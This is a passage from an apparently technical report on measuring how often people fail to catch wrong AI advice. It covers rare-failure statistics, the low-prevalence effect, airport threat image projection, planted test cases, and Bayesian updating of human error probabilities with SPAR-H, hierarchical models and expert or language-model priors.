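The 12 error-free diagnoses in the Korean simulator data are too few for the shortcut, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 22%. (Park and colleagues' limit of 14.5% is lower because their Bayesian calculation also uses a prior.)

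### From 100,000 decisions to one

Suppose an AI gives wrong advice once in 1,000 cases. A log of 100,000 decisions then contains about 100 cases of wrong advice. If people erred in 30 of them, the error rate under wrong advice (a) is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 21% to 40%. That is precise enough for many purposes, but someone first has to find those cases. Reviewers who read a random sample of 2,000 decisions would expect to find only two cases of wrong advice.

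If only one wrong recommendation in 100 is dangerous, the whole log contains about one dangerous case, and there is a 37% chance that it contains none. The analyst could be wrong to assume that people handle dangerous errors as they handle the others, because people may check more carefully when the stakes are high, or the dangerous errors may be the unusual ones that nobody has learned to recognise.

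| How often the advice is wrong | Decisions for 100 cases of wrong advice | Decisions for 100 dangerous cases, if 1 in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 6 in 100 | 1,700 | 170,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 10 billion |

Researchers can save a lot of human time by running the AI on archived cases with known answers. This measures how often the AI is wrong and produces a collection of real errors to show to people. However, those people will see as many errors in an afternoon as they would otherwise see in years.

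### 94% and one in a million

Bye says AI engineers might quote an accuracy of 94%, whereas acceptable failure rates in nuclear process control are around one in a million. Bye doesn't give that rate a unit, but if it is treated as a rate per decision, the 6% error rate implied by 94% accuracy is about 60,000 times higher.

An AI that is right 94% of the time is wrong in 6 cases out of 100. To bring the combined failure rate to one in a million, the person would have to miss no more than one wrong recommendation in 60,000. Demonstrating this by the rule of three would take 180,000 cases of wrong advice without a miss, which means 3 million recommendations in all.

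No published experiment suggests that such people exist. Even the advanced radiology residents, who were among the best performers, made the wrong management decision 11% of the time when the advice was wrong. With a = 0.1, wrong advice from this AI would get through in 6 of every 1,000 cases, 6,000 times the target. Other safeguards would have to make up the difference. Bye suggests confining the AI to a limited function and basing the safety claim on conventional systems that work in parallel with it. The analyst then no longer needs an extremely low a, and 100 cases of wrong advice may be enough to show that the human check adds some protection.

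### Why experimenters make failures common

An experimenter could reproduce a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by giving 100 people 1,000 cases each, with one piece of wrong advice near the end of each person's set. At a minute per case, this would take about 1,700 hours of participants' time and give 100 chances to observe how people respond to wrong advice. If one case in five had wrong advice, 500 cases would give the same number of chances in a little over eight hours.

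The shortcut changes how people behave. In visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first showed that misses rose from 7% to 30% when they cut the share of displays with a target from 50% to 1%.

The drop can be much steeper for the rarest items. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

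*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people were no worse at telling targets from other things, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average shift in this threshold was large (Hedges' g = 1.8).

Suppose a person viewing an image feels some level of suspicion and reports a target when that level passes a threshold. Suspicion follows one bell curve for images with a target and another for images without, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the person misses 16% of targets and raises a false alarm on 16% of the other images. Raising the threshold by 0.8 standard deviations cuts false alarms to about 4% but increases misses to 42%. If only 1% of images have a target, the person now makes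 far fewer errors overall. The higher threshold is therefore sensible if the aim is to reduce total errors, but not if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as when the target is a bomb.

Someone who uses a reliable AI is in a similar position, because challenging its advice will usually be a mistake. But this analogy is an inference, because the search experiments asked people to find objects, not to judge recommendations, and Caruso and colleagues mention AI cues only among other factors that can influence the effect. They also found few experiments with a prevalence below 1%, and the smaller studies they included reported larger shifts, which may reflect publication bias.

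Professional searchers showed no reliable difference from novices in this meta-analysis, so expertise may not remove the effect. Feedback after every trial made the effect larger, probably because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. The effect might therefore be smaller in a workplace where people seldom learn whether the AI was right than in some laboratories.

### The first failure

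Researchers also expect people to handle the first failure of a reliable system worse than later ones, because they learn from the first that the system can fail. Zhang and colleagues found that people in driving experiments took over faster the second time, which fits this pattern, though part of the improvement may come from practice with the simulator.

People benefit from having seen a failure only if they know it happened. In Vicente and Matute's cell experiment, students who weren't told which labels were wrong grew less careful. Hospital staff who never discover the AI's mistakes may therefore be as unprepared for a failure after years of use as they were for the first one.

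Frequent early failures can have the opposite effect. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which the automation's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Users' trust fell throughout, even after the automation became perfect. The experiment measured trust rather than error rates, but the result suggests that an experimenter can't undo the suspicion caused by early errors by adding good advice later.

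A better design would randomly assign people to receive their first wrong recommendation after either 20 or 500 correct ones, then compare the two groups' error rates. It would need many people, because each person can encounter only one first failure. Researchers do not appear to have run this comparison with AI advice, at least at realistic failure rates. The AI in the cell experiment was wrong on one sample in six, and most of the simulated and real systems in the clinical studies were wrong on between a fifth and a half of cases.

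### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) lets airports test screeners at work without waiting for a real threat. It superimposes a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb on the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it. The system records every hit and miss, which provides both the numerator and the denominator of the error rate.

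In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of records from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million projections and 728 screeners. The system added a threat to 2.9% of images, which implies that the screeners viewed roughly 41 million images. Even that many bags would contain too few real bombs and guns to measure a miss rate.

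*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences. The number needed for that reliability rose from 92 in the first half-year to 205 in the eighth. Screeners had become better at finding the projected items, possibly because they had learned the images, which left smaller differences between screeners to measure.

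The airport also sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who did well on TIP did better on these covert tests, which is good evidence that TIP measures a relevant skill. But they found only 79.5% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. The TIP miss rate would therefore have underestimated the HEP for real threats.

One reason is that some projections are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images from an airport with a TIP hit rate of 88%. About 34% of TIP images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of projections onto loose items in a tray but only 8% of those onto bags, so an airport could avoid most of them by projecting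 threats only onto bags.

### Does testing people make them better?

TIP also makes threats seem more common, and airports use it partly to counteract the low-prevalence effect. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags, with prohibited items common only in the fourth. Screeners found the items more often in that set, and still did better than before in the fifth, when the items were rare again. In other experiments, the benefit of such a burst wore off within a few dozen trials.

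Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, instead spread the test cases through the work. Students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Adding 50 test displays that all contained a T, with feedback after each, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the test displays. If this also applies to AI advice, planting wrong drug doses might help doctors catch wrong doses but not wrong diagnoses.

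Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a similar idea for cancer screening, using lay participants and artificial images. They compared double reading with single reading in which the reader also saw enough test cases to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, the test cases increased both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve readers' ability to tell targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe did not recommend a clinical trial.

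More false alarms could cancel out the benefit of planting wrong advice. In 100,000 real decisions with 100 cases of wrong advice, regular tests that reduce a from 40% to 30% would prevent 10 errors. If the same tests make people slightly too suspicious and raise the error rate under correct advice, r, from 2% to 2.1%, they would cause about 100 new errors. The tests may still be worthwhile if the 10 errors would have been fatal and the 100 only caused delays, but a hospital has to measure both rates to know. Ordinary TIP would not be a sufficient model because it records only hits and misses on projected threats, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score.

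### Planting wrong advice in live work

A missed TIP image is harmless because the weapon was never in the bag, but wrong advice about a real patient can cause harm. Staff who agree to be tested can't accept that risk on their patients' behalf. If a hospital planted 100 wrong recommendations and doctors followed 40% of them (a = 40%), they would make 40 wrong decisions about people who had not consented.

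Hiding a correct alert may be less safe than it looks. A doctor who believes the AI is monitoring the patient may look less carefully than one who has no AI, so the patient may get worse care than was normal before the hospital bought it. The hidden alert can then do the same harm as wrongly absent advice.

A hospital could come closer to TIP by inserting an archived scan, with wrong AI output attached, into a radiologist's queue. The radiologist would report it like any other scan. The system would then reveal the test and delete the report, so no patient's care would depend on it. This works less well on a ward, where the doctor can go to the bedside and discover that the patient isn't there. In a control room, an operator's action affects the plant at once, so planted advice should be tested in a simulator.

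The tests also can't be kept entirely secret. The screeners in Buser's data knew that TIP monitored them, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the test cases because deceiving professional radiologists about such a scheme is unrealistic. Staff who know that tests exist may be more careful with all advice, so the measured value of a applies only while the tests continue.

Collecting enough tests is manageable for a group but not for an individual. If a doctor makes 20 AI-assisted decisions a day and the hospital adds one test case for every 100 real cases, the doctor would see 20 test cases in 100 working days. Reaching 100 tests, the number that gave a reliability of 0.7 in baggage screening, would take two and a half years. Fifty such doctors would complete 1,000 tests in the same 100 days, enough for a good estimate of the group's a.

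The tests also need the right mix of errors. MITRE, an American research organisation, describes a 1968 simulator experiment on autopilot failures by Vreuls and colleagues. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft (18%), but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted off course (2%). A programme that planted only the second kind would have recorded about an eighth as many misses as one that planted only the first.

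Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", using language models' tendency to hallucinate to give operators good and bad advice in random order. He wants to keep operators active, but the system would also measure their performance if it recorded which advice was bad. The random order would stop operators from learning when to expect a test.

This is well worth trying as a training exercise in a simulator. In a live control room, it has the same ethical problem as planted advice in a hospital, and it would waste the operators' time when they have least to spare. It would also measure how operators behave towards an adviser they know is unreliable, so an analyst couldn't apply that value of a to an adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 cases.

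### Near misses, pooled sites and smaller steps

Studying near misses gives an analyst more cases without planting wrong advice. Suppose doctors accept 300 wrong recommendations, pharmacists stop 280 of the resulting prescriptions, and 20 reach patients. The analyst can learn much more about why doctors accept wrong advice from the 280 near misses than from the other 20 cases. But the near misses include only errors that a pharmacist could recognise, and the other 20 may be of a different kind. The cockpit automation working group found this sort of difference between voluntary reports and accidents. Calculating how often doctors accept wrong advice also requires a count of the wrong recommendations they rejected.

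Pooling sites increases the number of cases. Twenty hospitals with 100,000 decisions each would together have about 2,000 cases of wrong advice, 20 of them dangerous, if the AI is wrong as often as in the earlier example. The hospitals need the same software version and the same definition of an error. They also have to share their data, which even a legal or policy requirement doesn't guarantee. GAO (2016), the US congressional audit office, reported that airports had not submitted all their TIP results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

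Collecting more decisions at each site doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by differences between sites. If a varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average from ten hospitals has a 95% margin of about 9 points either way, however long their logs are. Similarly, if 20 hospitals encounter the same software fault, that is evidence about only one kind of failure.

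The most tempting shortcut is to measure frequent steps separately and multiply their error rates. Suppose wrong advice reaches a patient only if both a doctor and a pharmacist miss it, and each catches all of 300 test errors. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.01 for each person's miss rate, and the product is 0.0001. Supporting that figure directly would take 30,000 cases of wrong advice instead of 600 tests.

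*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining such bounds makes the result increasingly conservative. In this example, a simple Bayesian calculation gives a 95% bound of about 0.00004 for the pair, so the product is a little over twice as high as necessary.

That margin is small compared with how much the bound rises if the checks are not independent. If the pharmacist misses half of the errors the doctor missed, the bound becomes 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which is 50 times the product. Chen and Howe cite earlier search experiments in which the second person tended to miss the same targets as the first. The dependence can also be weaker than analysts expect, as it was for the Halden crews.

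The analyst can measure this dependence without waiting for both checks to fail in live work. Researchers can give pharmacists archived prescriptions in which a doctor accepted wrong advice, mixed with enough ordinary ones to hide them. A hundred of the flawed prescriptions would show, to within about 10 percentage points, how often the pharmacist's check fails after the doctor's has failed. Multiplying that rate by the doctor's failure rate gives the rate at which both checks fail.

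## How can a few observations update a generic estimate?

An analyst with records of only 20 responses to wrong advice knows a little about a, the error rate under wrong advice. The analyst can use Bayes' theorem to combine those 20 cases with an earlier estimate, such as an HEP from a published table. The arithmetic is easy, but choosing the earlier estimate is harder, and for AI advice that choice can affect the answer more than the data do.

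### Adding errors and successes

The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the HEP, p, before seeing the data. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1). The chance of x errors in n independent opportunities is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the product of the two:

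p^(α+x−1) × (1−p)^(β+n−x−1)

The posterior is another beta distribution, Beta(α+x, β+n−x), so updating means adding the errors to α and the successes to β. The prior therefore has the same influence as α errors in α+β earlier opportunities. The mean of a beta distribution is α/(α+β), so Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 0.1 and the same weight as 20 opportunities. If people then make 4 errors in 20 new opportunities, the posterior is Beta(6, 34). Its mean is 0.15, halfway between the prior mean of 0.1 and the observed rate of 0.2, because the two have equal weight.

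Analysts who don't want to rely on an earlier estimate often use the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which has only as much weight as one observed opportunity for error. Park and colleagues used it for the 12 error-free diagnoses in the Korean simulator data and got a mean HEP of 0.5/13, or 0.038.

### Turning SPAR-H into a prior

Groth, Smith and colleagues, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, used simulator data to update HEPs from SPAR-H. That method starts from a nominal HEP, N, of 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action. The analyst rates eight performance shaping factors, each rating has a multiplier, and S is the product of the eight multipliers. With up to two unfavourable factors,

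HEP = N × S

With three or more, a second formula keeps the result below 1:

HEP = N × S / (N × (S − 1) + 1)

Suppose a crew has barely adequate time for an action (multiplier 10), high stress (2), a moderately complex task (2) and poor procedures (5), and the other factors are normal. The product of the multipliers, S, is then 200, and the HEP is 0.2/1.199, or 0.167.

These formulas give only a single number. Groth and colleagues treated it as the mean of a beta prior with α fixed at 0.5, the kind of distribution SPAR-H uses to express uncertainty about an HEP. They chose β to match the mean, so a mean of 0.167 gives Beta(0.5, 2.5). Statisticians call this a constrained non-informative prior because it is meant to add as little information as possible beyond the mean.

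The data came from 15 runs that Halden's researchers conducted with four crews at an American training simulator. Groth and colleagues rated the SPAR-H factors from anonymised records of the runs and found four different contexts.

| Context | SPAR-H mean | Failures | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 0.001 | 0 of 4 | 0.00099 |
| Barely adequate time, high stress, moderate complexity, poor procedures | 0.167 | 1 of 4 | 0.214 |
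| The same runs with a 40-minute limit | 0.167 | 3 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Inadequate time and five other unfavourable factors | 1 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| Extra time, all else normal | 0.0001 | 0 of 3 | 0.0001 |

The second and third rows describe the same four crews, who had to isolate a ruptured steam generator before a relief valve opened. One crew failed to do so. Two others succeeded but took longer than the 40 minutes the experimenters allowed. Defining failure by the time limit instead of the valve opening changed the posterior mean more than the update did under the valve definition.

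Groth and colleagues conclude that SPAR-H underestimates the HEP in this context. The evidence for this is thin, because even if their prior were right, there would be a 40% chance of at least one failure among four crews and a 7% chance of at least three. They also say the data make SPAR-H more credible in the contexts where the mean hardly moved, but those data could hardly have contradicted it. Crews with an HEP of 0.1, a hundred times the SPAR-H value in the first row, would still have a 66% chance of four successes in a row. Where time was inadequate, the prior was Beta(50000, 0.5), so the posterior mean would still have been 0.9999 if all four of those crews had succeeded.

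Fixing α at 0.5 also ties the strength of the prior to its mean. A prior with a mean of 0.1 carries as much weight as 5 opportunities, one with a mean of 0.01 as much as 50, and one with a mean of 0.001 as much as 500. A lower published HEP therefore takes more data to shift, whether or not good evidence supported it. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that this prior is hard to shift with sparse data when errors are rare, and suggest comparing it with other priors.

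### A generic estimate meets wrong advice

Suppose a table gives an HEP of 0.01 for missing a fault on a display, and an analyst uses it as the mean of a prior for a. With α = 0.5, the prior is Beta(0.5, 49.5). Reviewers then find 20 cases in which the AI's advice was wrong, and the person's final decision was also wrong in 6 of them.

The posterior is Beta(6.5, 63.5), with a mean of 0.093 and a 90% interval from about 0.04 to 0.16. With the Jeffreys prior, the same data give Beta(6.5, 14.5), with a mean of 0.31 and an interval from about 0.16 to 0.48. The observed rate of 0.30 is far above the first interval, even though those 20 cases are the only evidence here about wrong advice. If people kept erring at that rate, it would take 240 cases of wrong advice to raise the first mean to 0.25.

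An analyst can test a prior by calculating how unlikely the data would be if the prior were right. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), about 84% of samples of 20 cases would contain no errors, and only about 1 in 12,000 would contain six or more. A sample with six or more errors therefore conflicts strongly with the prior, and averaging the two sources does not resolve the conflict.

The most likely explanation is that the table and the 20 cases measure different things. The generic 0.01 is the error rate for people who look at a display when nothing is steering them towards the wrong answer. It may be a reasonable prior for the unaided error rate, but it isn't one for *a*.

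Some generic estimates come closer. *KRAIL* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two entries from the NRC's IDHEAS-DATA for crews who dismiss critical data while assessing an emergency. The human error probability (HEP) is 0.0016 if the crew has not formed a mistaken expectation and 0.25 if it has, with no confirming information in either case. A wrong diagnosis from an AI can give a crew a mistaken expectation, so the second entry is the natural one to use. However, both values are expert judgements, and the experts were not asked about AI.

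The analyst could also multiply the odds for the generic 0.01 by about 11, the odds ratio from the experiments with dark and light cells, which gives a probability of about 0.1. Or they could start from the ten values of a in the table of clinical reader studies, which average about 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation is roughly Beta(2.6, 2.6).

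| Prior for a | Prior mean | Worth in opportunities | Mean after 6 errors in 20 | Chance of 6 or more errors if the prior is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, no mistaken expectation | 0.01 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.00008 |
| Generic, raised by the lay odds ratio | 0.10 | 5 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Generic, mistaken expectation formed | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Jeffreys | 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Clinical reader studies | 0.50 | 5.2 | 0.34 | 0.82 |

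The last four priors come from very different sources but lead to estimates between 0.26 and 0.34. An analyst who distrusts any one of them can report that range. The first prior leads to a different estimate because it is both wrong for the task and ten times as strong as the next strongest.

Someone who still thinks the 0.01 might apply can use a mixture of priors, for example 95% generic and 5% Jeffreys. Six errors in 20 cases are so unlikely under the generic prior that its probability falls from 95% to about 4%, and the combined mean is 0.30. If there had been no errors in the 20 cases, the generic prior would have kept nearly all of its probability. A mixture therefore limits the damage from a wrong generic estimate while changing a correct one very little.

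All these calculations treat the 20 cases as independent. If five people had each seen four cases, and responses from the same person had a correlation of 0.5, the usual correction would reduce the 20 cases to the equivalent of 8 independent ones. The Jeffreys mean would barely change, but the 90% interval would widen to about 0.1 to 0.6.

### Giving less relevant data less weight

Analysts often have older data that are relevant but not an exact match. Suppose that, besides the 20 cases from its own wards, a hospital has results from an experiment in which clinicians erred in 20 of the 200 cases where the AI gave wrong advice. The researchers had warned those clinicians that the AI would make mistakes, and most of its mistakes were easy to spot. Ignoring the experiment would waste information, but counting it in full would let it far outweigh the hospital's own data.

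A compromise is to multiply the older errors and successes by a weight between 0 and 1 before adding them. If the older data contain x₀ errors in n₀ opportunities and the weight is d, the posterior is

Beta(α + d·x₀ + x, β + d·(n₀ − x₀) + n − x)

With d = 0.1, the 20 errors in 200 count as 2 errors in 20. Adding both these counts and the hospital's own 6 errors in 20 to the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean of 8.5/41, or 0.21.

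How much weight to give an experiment is a judgement, because no formula can measure its relevance. Drug regulators face the same difficulty when a company wants to strengthen a small trial with data from earlier ones, which is called borrowing. FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), covers borrowing and how to evaluate a trial's design. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026), the guidance's central message is that sponsors should justify their priors, especially when they borrow, and work out in advance how the design would perform.

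Safety analysts can do the same. Suppose the hospital will credit the human check if its estimate of a is below 0.2, but the true value on its wards is 0.3. The last column below shows how often the hospital would wrongly credit the check after observing 20 of its own cases.

| Weight on the experiment | Counts as | Mean after 6 errors in 20 | Chance of wrongly crediting the check |
|---|---|---|---|
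| 0 | Nothing | 0.31 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2 errors in 20 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 0.25 | 5 errors in 50 | 0.16 | 89% |
| 1 | 20 errors in 200 | 0.12 | 100% |

Even a weight of 0.25 makes the hospital's own observations nearly irrelevant here, because a quarter of a large experiment is still much larger than 20 cases. With full weight, the hospital would credit the check even if its clinicians erred in all 20 cases. An analyst should therefore look at how many opportunities the older data will count for, and fix the weight before seeing the new results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the weight that gives the wanted answer.

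### What pooling hides

The simple update assumes that a single HEP applies to every crew and every task of a given kind. Greco, Podofillini and Dang (2021), in *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability in simulator data*, show what goes wrong when this assumption is false. In an invented example, crews who see conflicting indications fail to diagnose a ruptured tube in 3 of 50 attempts and a small coolant leak in 7 of 50. Pooling the results gives 10 failures in 100, even though the HEP may differ between the two tasks and between crews.

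Their alternative is a hierarchical model, which has one distribution inside another. Each specific task has its own HEP, drawn from a distribution that covers all the tasks in the category. Each crew then has its own HEP for that task, drawn from a distribution around the task's value. The data update the analyst's beliefs about the centre and width of these distributions. If both are lognormal, their variances add on the logarithmic scale:

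total variance = variance between tasks + variance between crews

Greco and colleagues tested the model on artificial data, for which they knew the true HEPs. In one test, these had a median of 0.05, and 90% of them lay between 0.025 and 0.10. The table compares the two methods' results and adds a set of real observations from Korean simulators, in which a supervisor had to tell an operator to work a control.

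| Data | 90% range, pooled | 90% range, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial: 11 failures in 200 | 0.032–0.083 | 0.003–0.138 |
| Artificial: 58 failures in 1,000 | 0.046–0.071 | 0.011–0.138 |
| Real: 40 failures in 830 | 0.036–0.064 | 0.008–0.112 |

The pooled range was already too narrow after 200 runs, and more data made it narrower. It describes uncertainty about the average HEP, which shrinks as data accumulate even though the differences between crews and tasks do not. The hierarchical range was too wide at first and slowly approached the true range.

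The average is a poor guide to one particular plant, though Greco and colleagues accept that analysts sometimes want it, for instance to compare the effect of two conditions. They used the results from the 200 artificial runs as a prior, then supposed that ten crews at a new plant had two failures between them. With the pooled prior, the estimated HEP rose only from 0.055 to about 0.06. With the hierarchical prior, it rose from 0.052 to 0.093, because that prior allowed for plants that differ from the average. A hospital that starts from other hospitals' pooled results would be similarly slow to discover that its own staff accept more wrong advice.

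The model needs a lot of data. For HEPs around 0.05, it needed about 300 runs to bring the 95th percentile down to roughly 30 times the 5th. For HEPs around 0.005, 1,000 runs were not quite enough. Good prior information about both the average and the spread reduced these requirements to about 50 and 200 runs. But a prior that was wrong by a factor of ten distorted the results at those sample sizes, so Greco and colleagues suggest checking whether the median has moved a long way. In the AI example, the generic prior's median rises about nineteenfold after 20 cases, which is as clear a sign as the 1 in 12,000 figure that the prior may be wrong.

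Differences between people are harder to separate from differences between tasks than the two-level design suggests. Each crew in these data attempted a given task only once, so the calculations estimate the total spread but can't show how much of it comes from crews. They also assume that a crew that does badly on one task is no more likely to do badly on the next. That assumption would be poor for AI advice, since some students in the cell experiments followed almost every wrong label and others hardly any. Clinical reader studies can better separate the two kinds of difference because many people judge the same cases and each person judges many cases.

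The lognormal distribution can also produce error rates above 1, which are impossible, when typical rates are high. If the median error rate were 0.3 and the 95th percentile were five times that, about 11% of people would have an error rate above 1. An analyst can avoid this by applying the model to the log odds instead of the log probability.

### Factors with hardly any data

Most HRA methods multiply a base HEP by the effects of several factors, so a gap in the data for one factor makes the whole estimate less certain. *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors* (Radziszewski and Sakurahara, 2026), a University of Pittsburgh study, examines the size of this effect. It uses a simplified version of the NRC's IDHEAS-ECA method, with two base HEPs and two multiplying factors. The data are 21 synthetic entries, each recording the number of errors in a number of trials. They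 have the same lack of entries for harsh conditions that the researchers saw in IDHEAS-DATA.

In three example calculations, the 95th percentile of the final HEP was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th. The researchers report that this ratio can reach 5 to 10 where a factor has fewer than three data entries. They describe the findings as preliminary and are repeating the analysis with the full method and the real database. Their sensitivity analysis is probably the most useful part, because it shows which factor contributes most to the uncertainty and therefore where new data would help most. In one example, the largest contributor was a factor level with no data entries.

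Wrong AI advice would be a factor of that kind, and the uncertainty would probably be larger than these ratios suggest. The researchers assumed that every multiplier lies between 1 and 5. Without data, a multiplier's posterior is the same as its prior, whose 95th percentile is 4 times its 5th. If the range were 1 to 20, the ratio would be about 10. The wider range is reasonable, since wrong labels multiplied the error rate by 8 in one of the cell experiments. The Pittsburgh model also uses a single HEP for each combination of conditions, so it leaves out the differences between crews that made the hierarchical ranges so wide.

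### Priors from experts and language models

When neither a table nor an older experiment fits, the analyst can ask experts. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018), in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*, propose taking prior information from existing HRA methods, published research or formal expert elicitation, then updating it with data from crews' training. If experts expect a to be about 0.25 and are 95% sure that it is below roughly 0.5, Beta(2, 6) represents their view. That prior has the same weight as eight observed opportunities for error, so observing 6 errors in 20 opportunities would move the mean to 8/28, or 0.29. Telling experts how many observations their answer is equivalent to is a useful check, because someone who gives a very narrow range may not realise that it implies as much evidence as 500 observed cases.

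Language models can now search HRA databases for a suitable estimate. In the KRAIL system, four AI agents break down a described task, and a model uses IDHEAS-DATA to propose the type of failure and the conditions that apply. An expert accepts or corrects the proposal, and the system then looks up the matching error rate. This takes about 100 seconds per task, much faster than a doctoral student classifying the task by hand.

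Its accuracy is harder to judge. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 96 entries, prepared partly with a language model. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model's top five answers included the right performance factor only about 72 to 89% of the time, depending on the type of task. Choosing the wrong factor could mean using 0.0016 instead of 0.25. The test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and current models may well do better, but the database contains no error rates for AI advice.

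Hildebrandt (2026), in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, warns that a language model may invent details of the plant or produce a plausible number that nobody has reviewed. Giving the model the right documents helps only partly, because it can still apply them at the wrong step. Hildebrandt proposes that the model complete one small step at a time, attach evidence to each claim and stop when a source is missing. The inputs to the human error probability would remain a draft until a human analyst accepted them.

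A prior from either source must not already include the data the analyst is about to add. If an expert has read the report of the 6 errors in 20, or a language model has found it in a database, updating with the same 20 cases counts them twice. The mean may look reasonable, but the interval will be too narrow.

### Do people behave the same way in service?

Updating an operational HEP with simulator data assumes that, in a given context, operators respond the same way in a simulator as in a real event. Groth and colleagues state this assumption in the SPAR-H study. They argue that it doesn't matter if simulated accidents are harder than real ones, because the method estimates the chance of error in a given context, not overall.

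This is a good answer to the complaint that simulators contain too many difficult accidents, but only if SPAR-H's eight factors capture every relevant difference between the simulator and the plant. The factors are time, stress, complexity, experience, procedures, interface, fitness for duty and work processes. None of them covers whether someone expects something to break, or has used an aid that has been right for a year. Those are the differences most likely to change how carefully someone checks AI advice.

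The evidence from neighbouring fields is discouraging. Airport screeners found a smaller share of real prohibited items than of projected ones, even at the same checkpoint and doing the same job. Licensed operators' error rates in controlling a changing process by hand also differed widely between simulators. Full-scope simulators should be better guides to real performance than simplified ones, though, because they copy the real control room far more closely.

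A hospital could test the assumption by comparing planted test cases with an audit of live cases in which the advice was wrong. Suppose clinicians err in 30 of 100 planted cases and 45 of 100 live ones. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 90% interval from about 4 to 26, so the planted cases underestimate a. With 20 cases of each kind and the same error rates, the interval would run from about −10 to 40 points, and the analyst could not tell whether the planted cases underestimate a. Until someone has run a large enough comparison, test results should get less weight in the calculation.

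### When the AI changes

Greco and colleagues expect new data to replace older evidence gradually as plants change, but an AI system can change suddenly. Even if a new version makes fewer mistakes, its users may become worse at catching the ones that remain.

In the earlier example, half of the system's mistakes are obvious (people miss 5%) and half are subtle (people miss 50%), so people make 55 errors in 200 cases of wrong advice. An update to the AI removes all the obvious mistakes. The AI is now wrong half as often, but people's error rate when it is wrong, a, rises from 27.5% to 50%. In the first 20 cases of wrong advice after the update, people make 10 errors. If the analyst starts from the Jeffreys prior and gives the old data full weight, the estimate of a is 65.5/221, or 0.30. With a weight of 0.1 on the old data it is 0.39, and with no weight it is 0.50.

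A blanket discount helps, but the analyst can often get a better estimate by running the new version on the old cases. If it gives the same wrong advice on a case, the record of how people responded is still relevant, but if it now gives the right advice, the case should no longer count towards *a*. In this example, the 100 subtle mistakes would remain, with 50 errors, and adding the 10 errors in 20 new cases would give an estimate of 0.50 based on 120 cases instead of 20. The old cases may still need a weight below 1, because people may check an AI less carefully when it is wrong less often.
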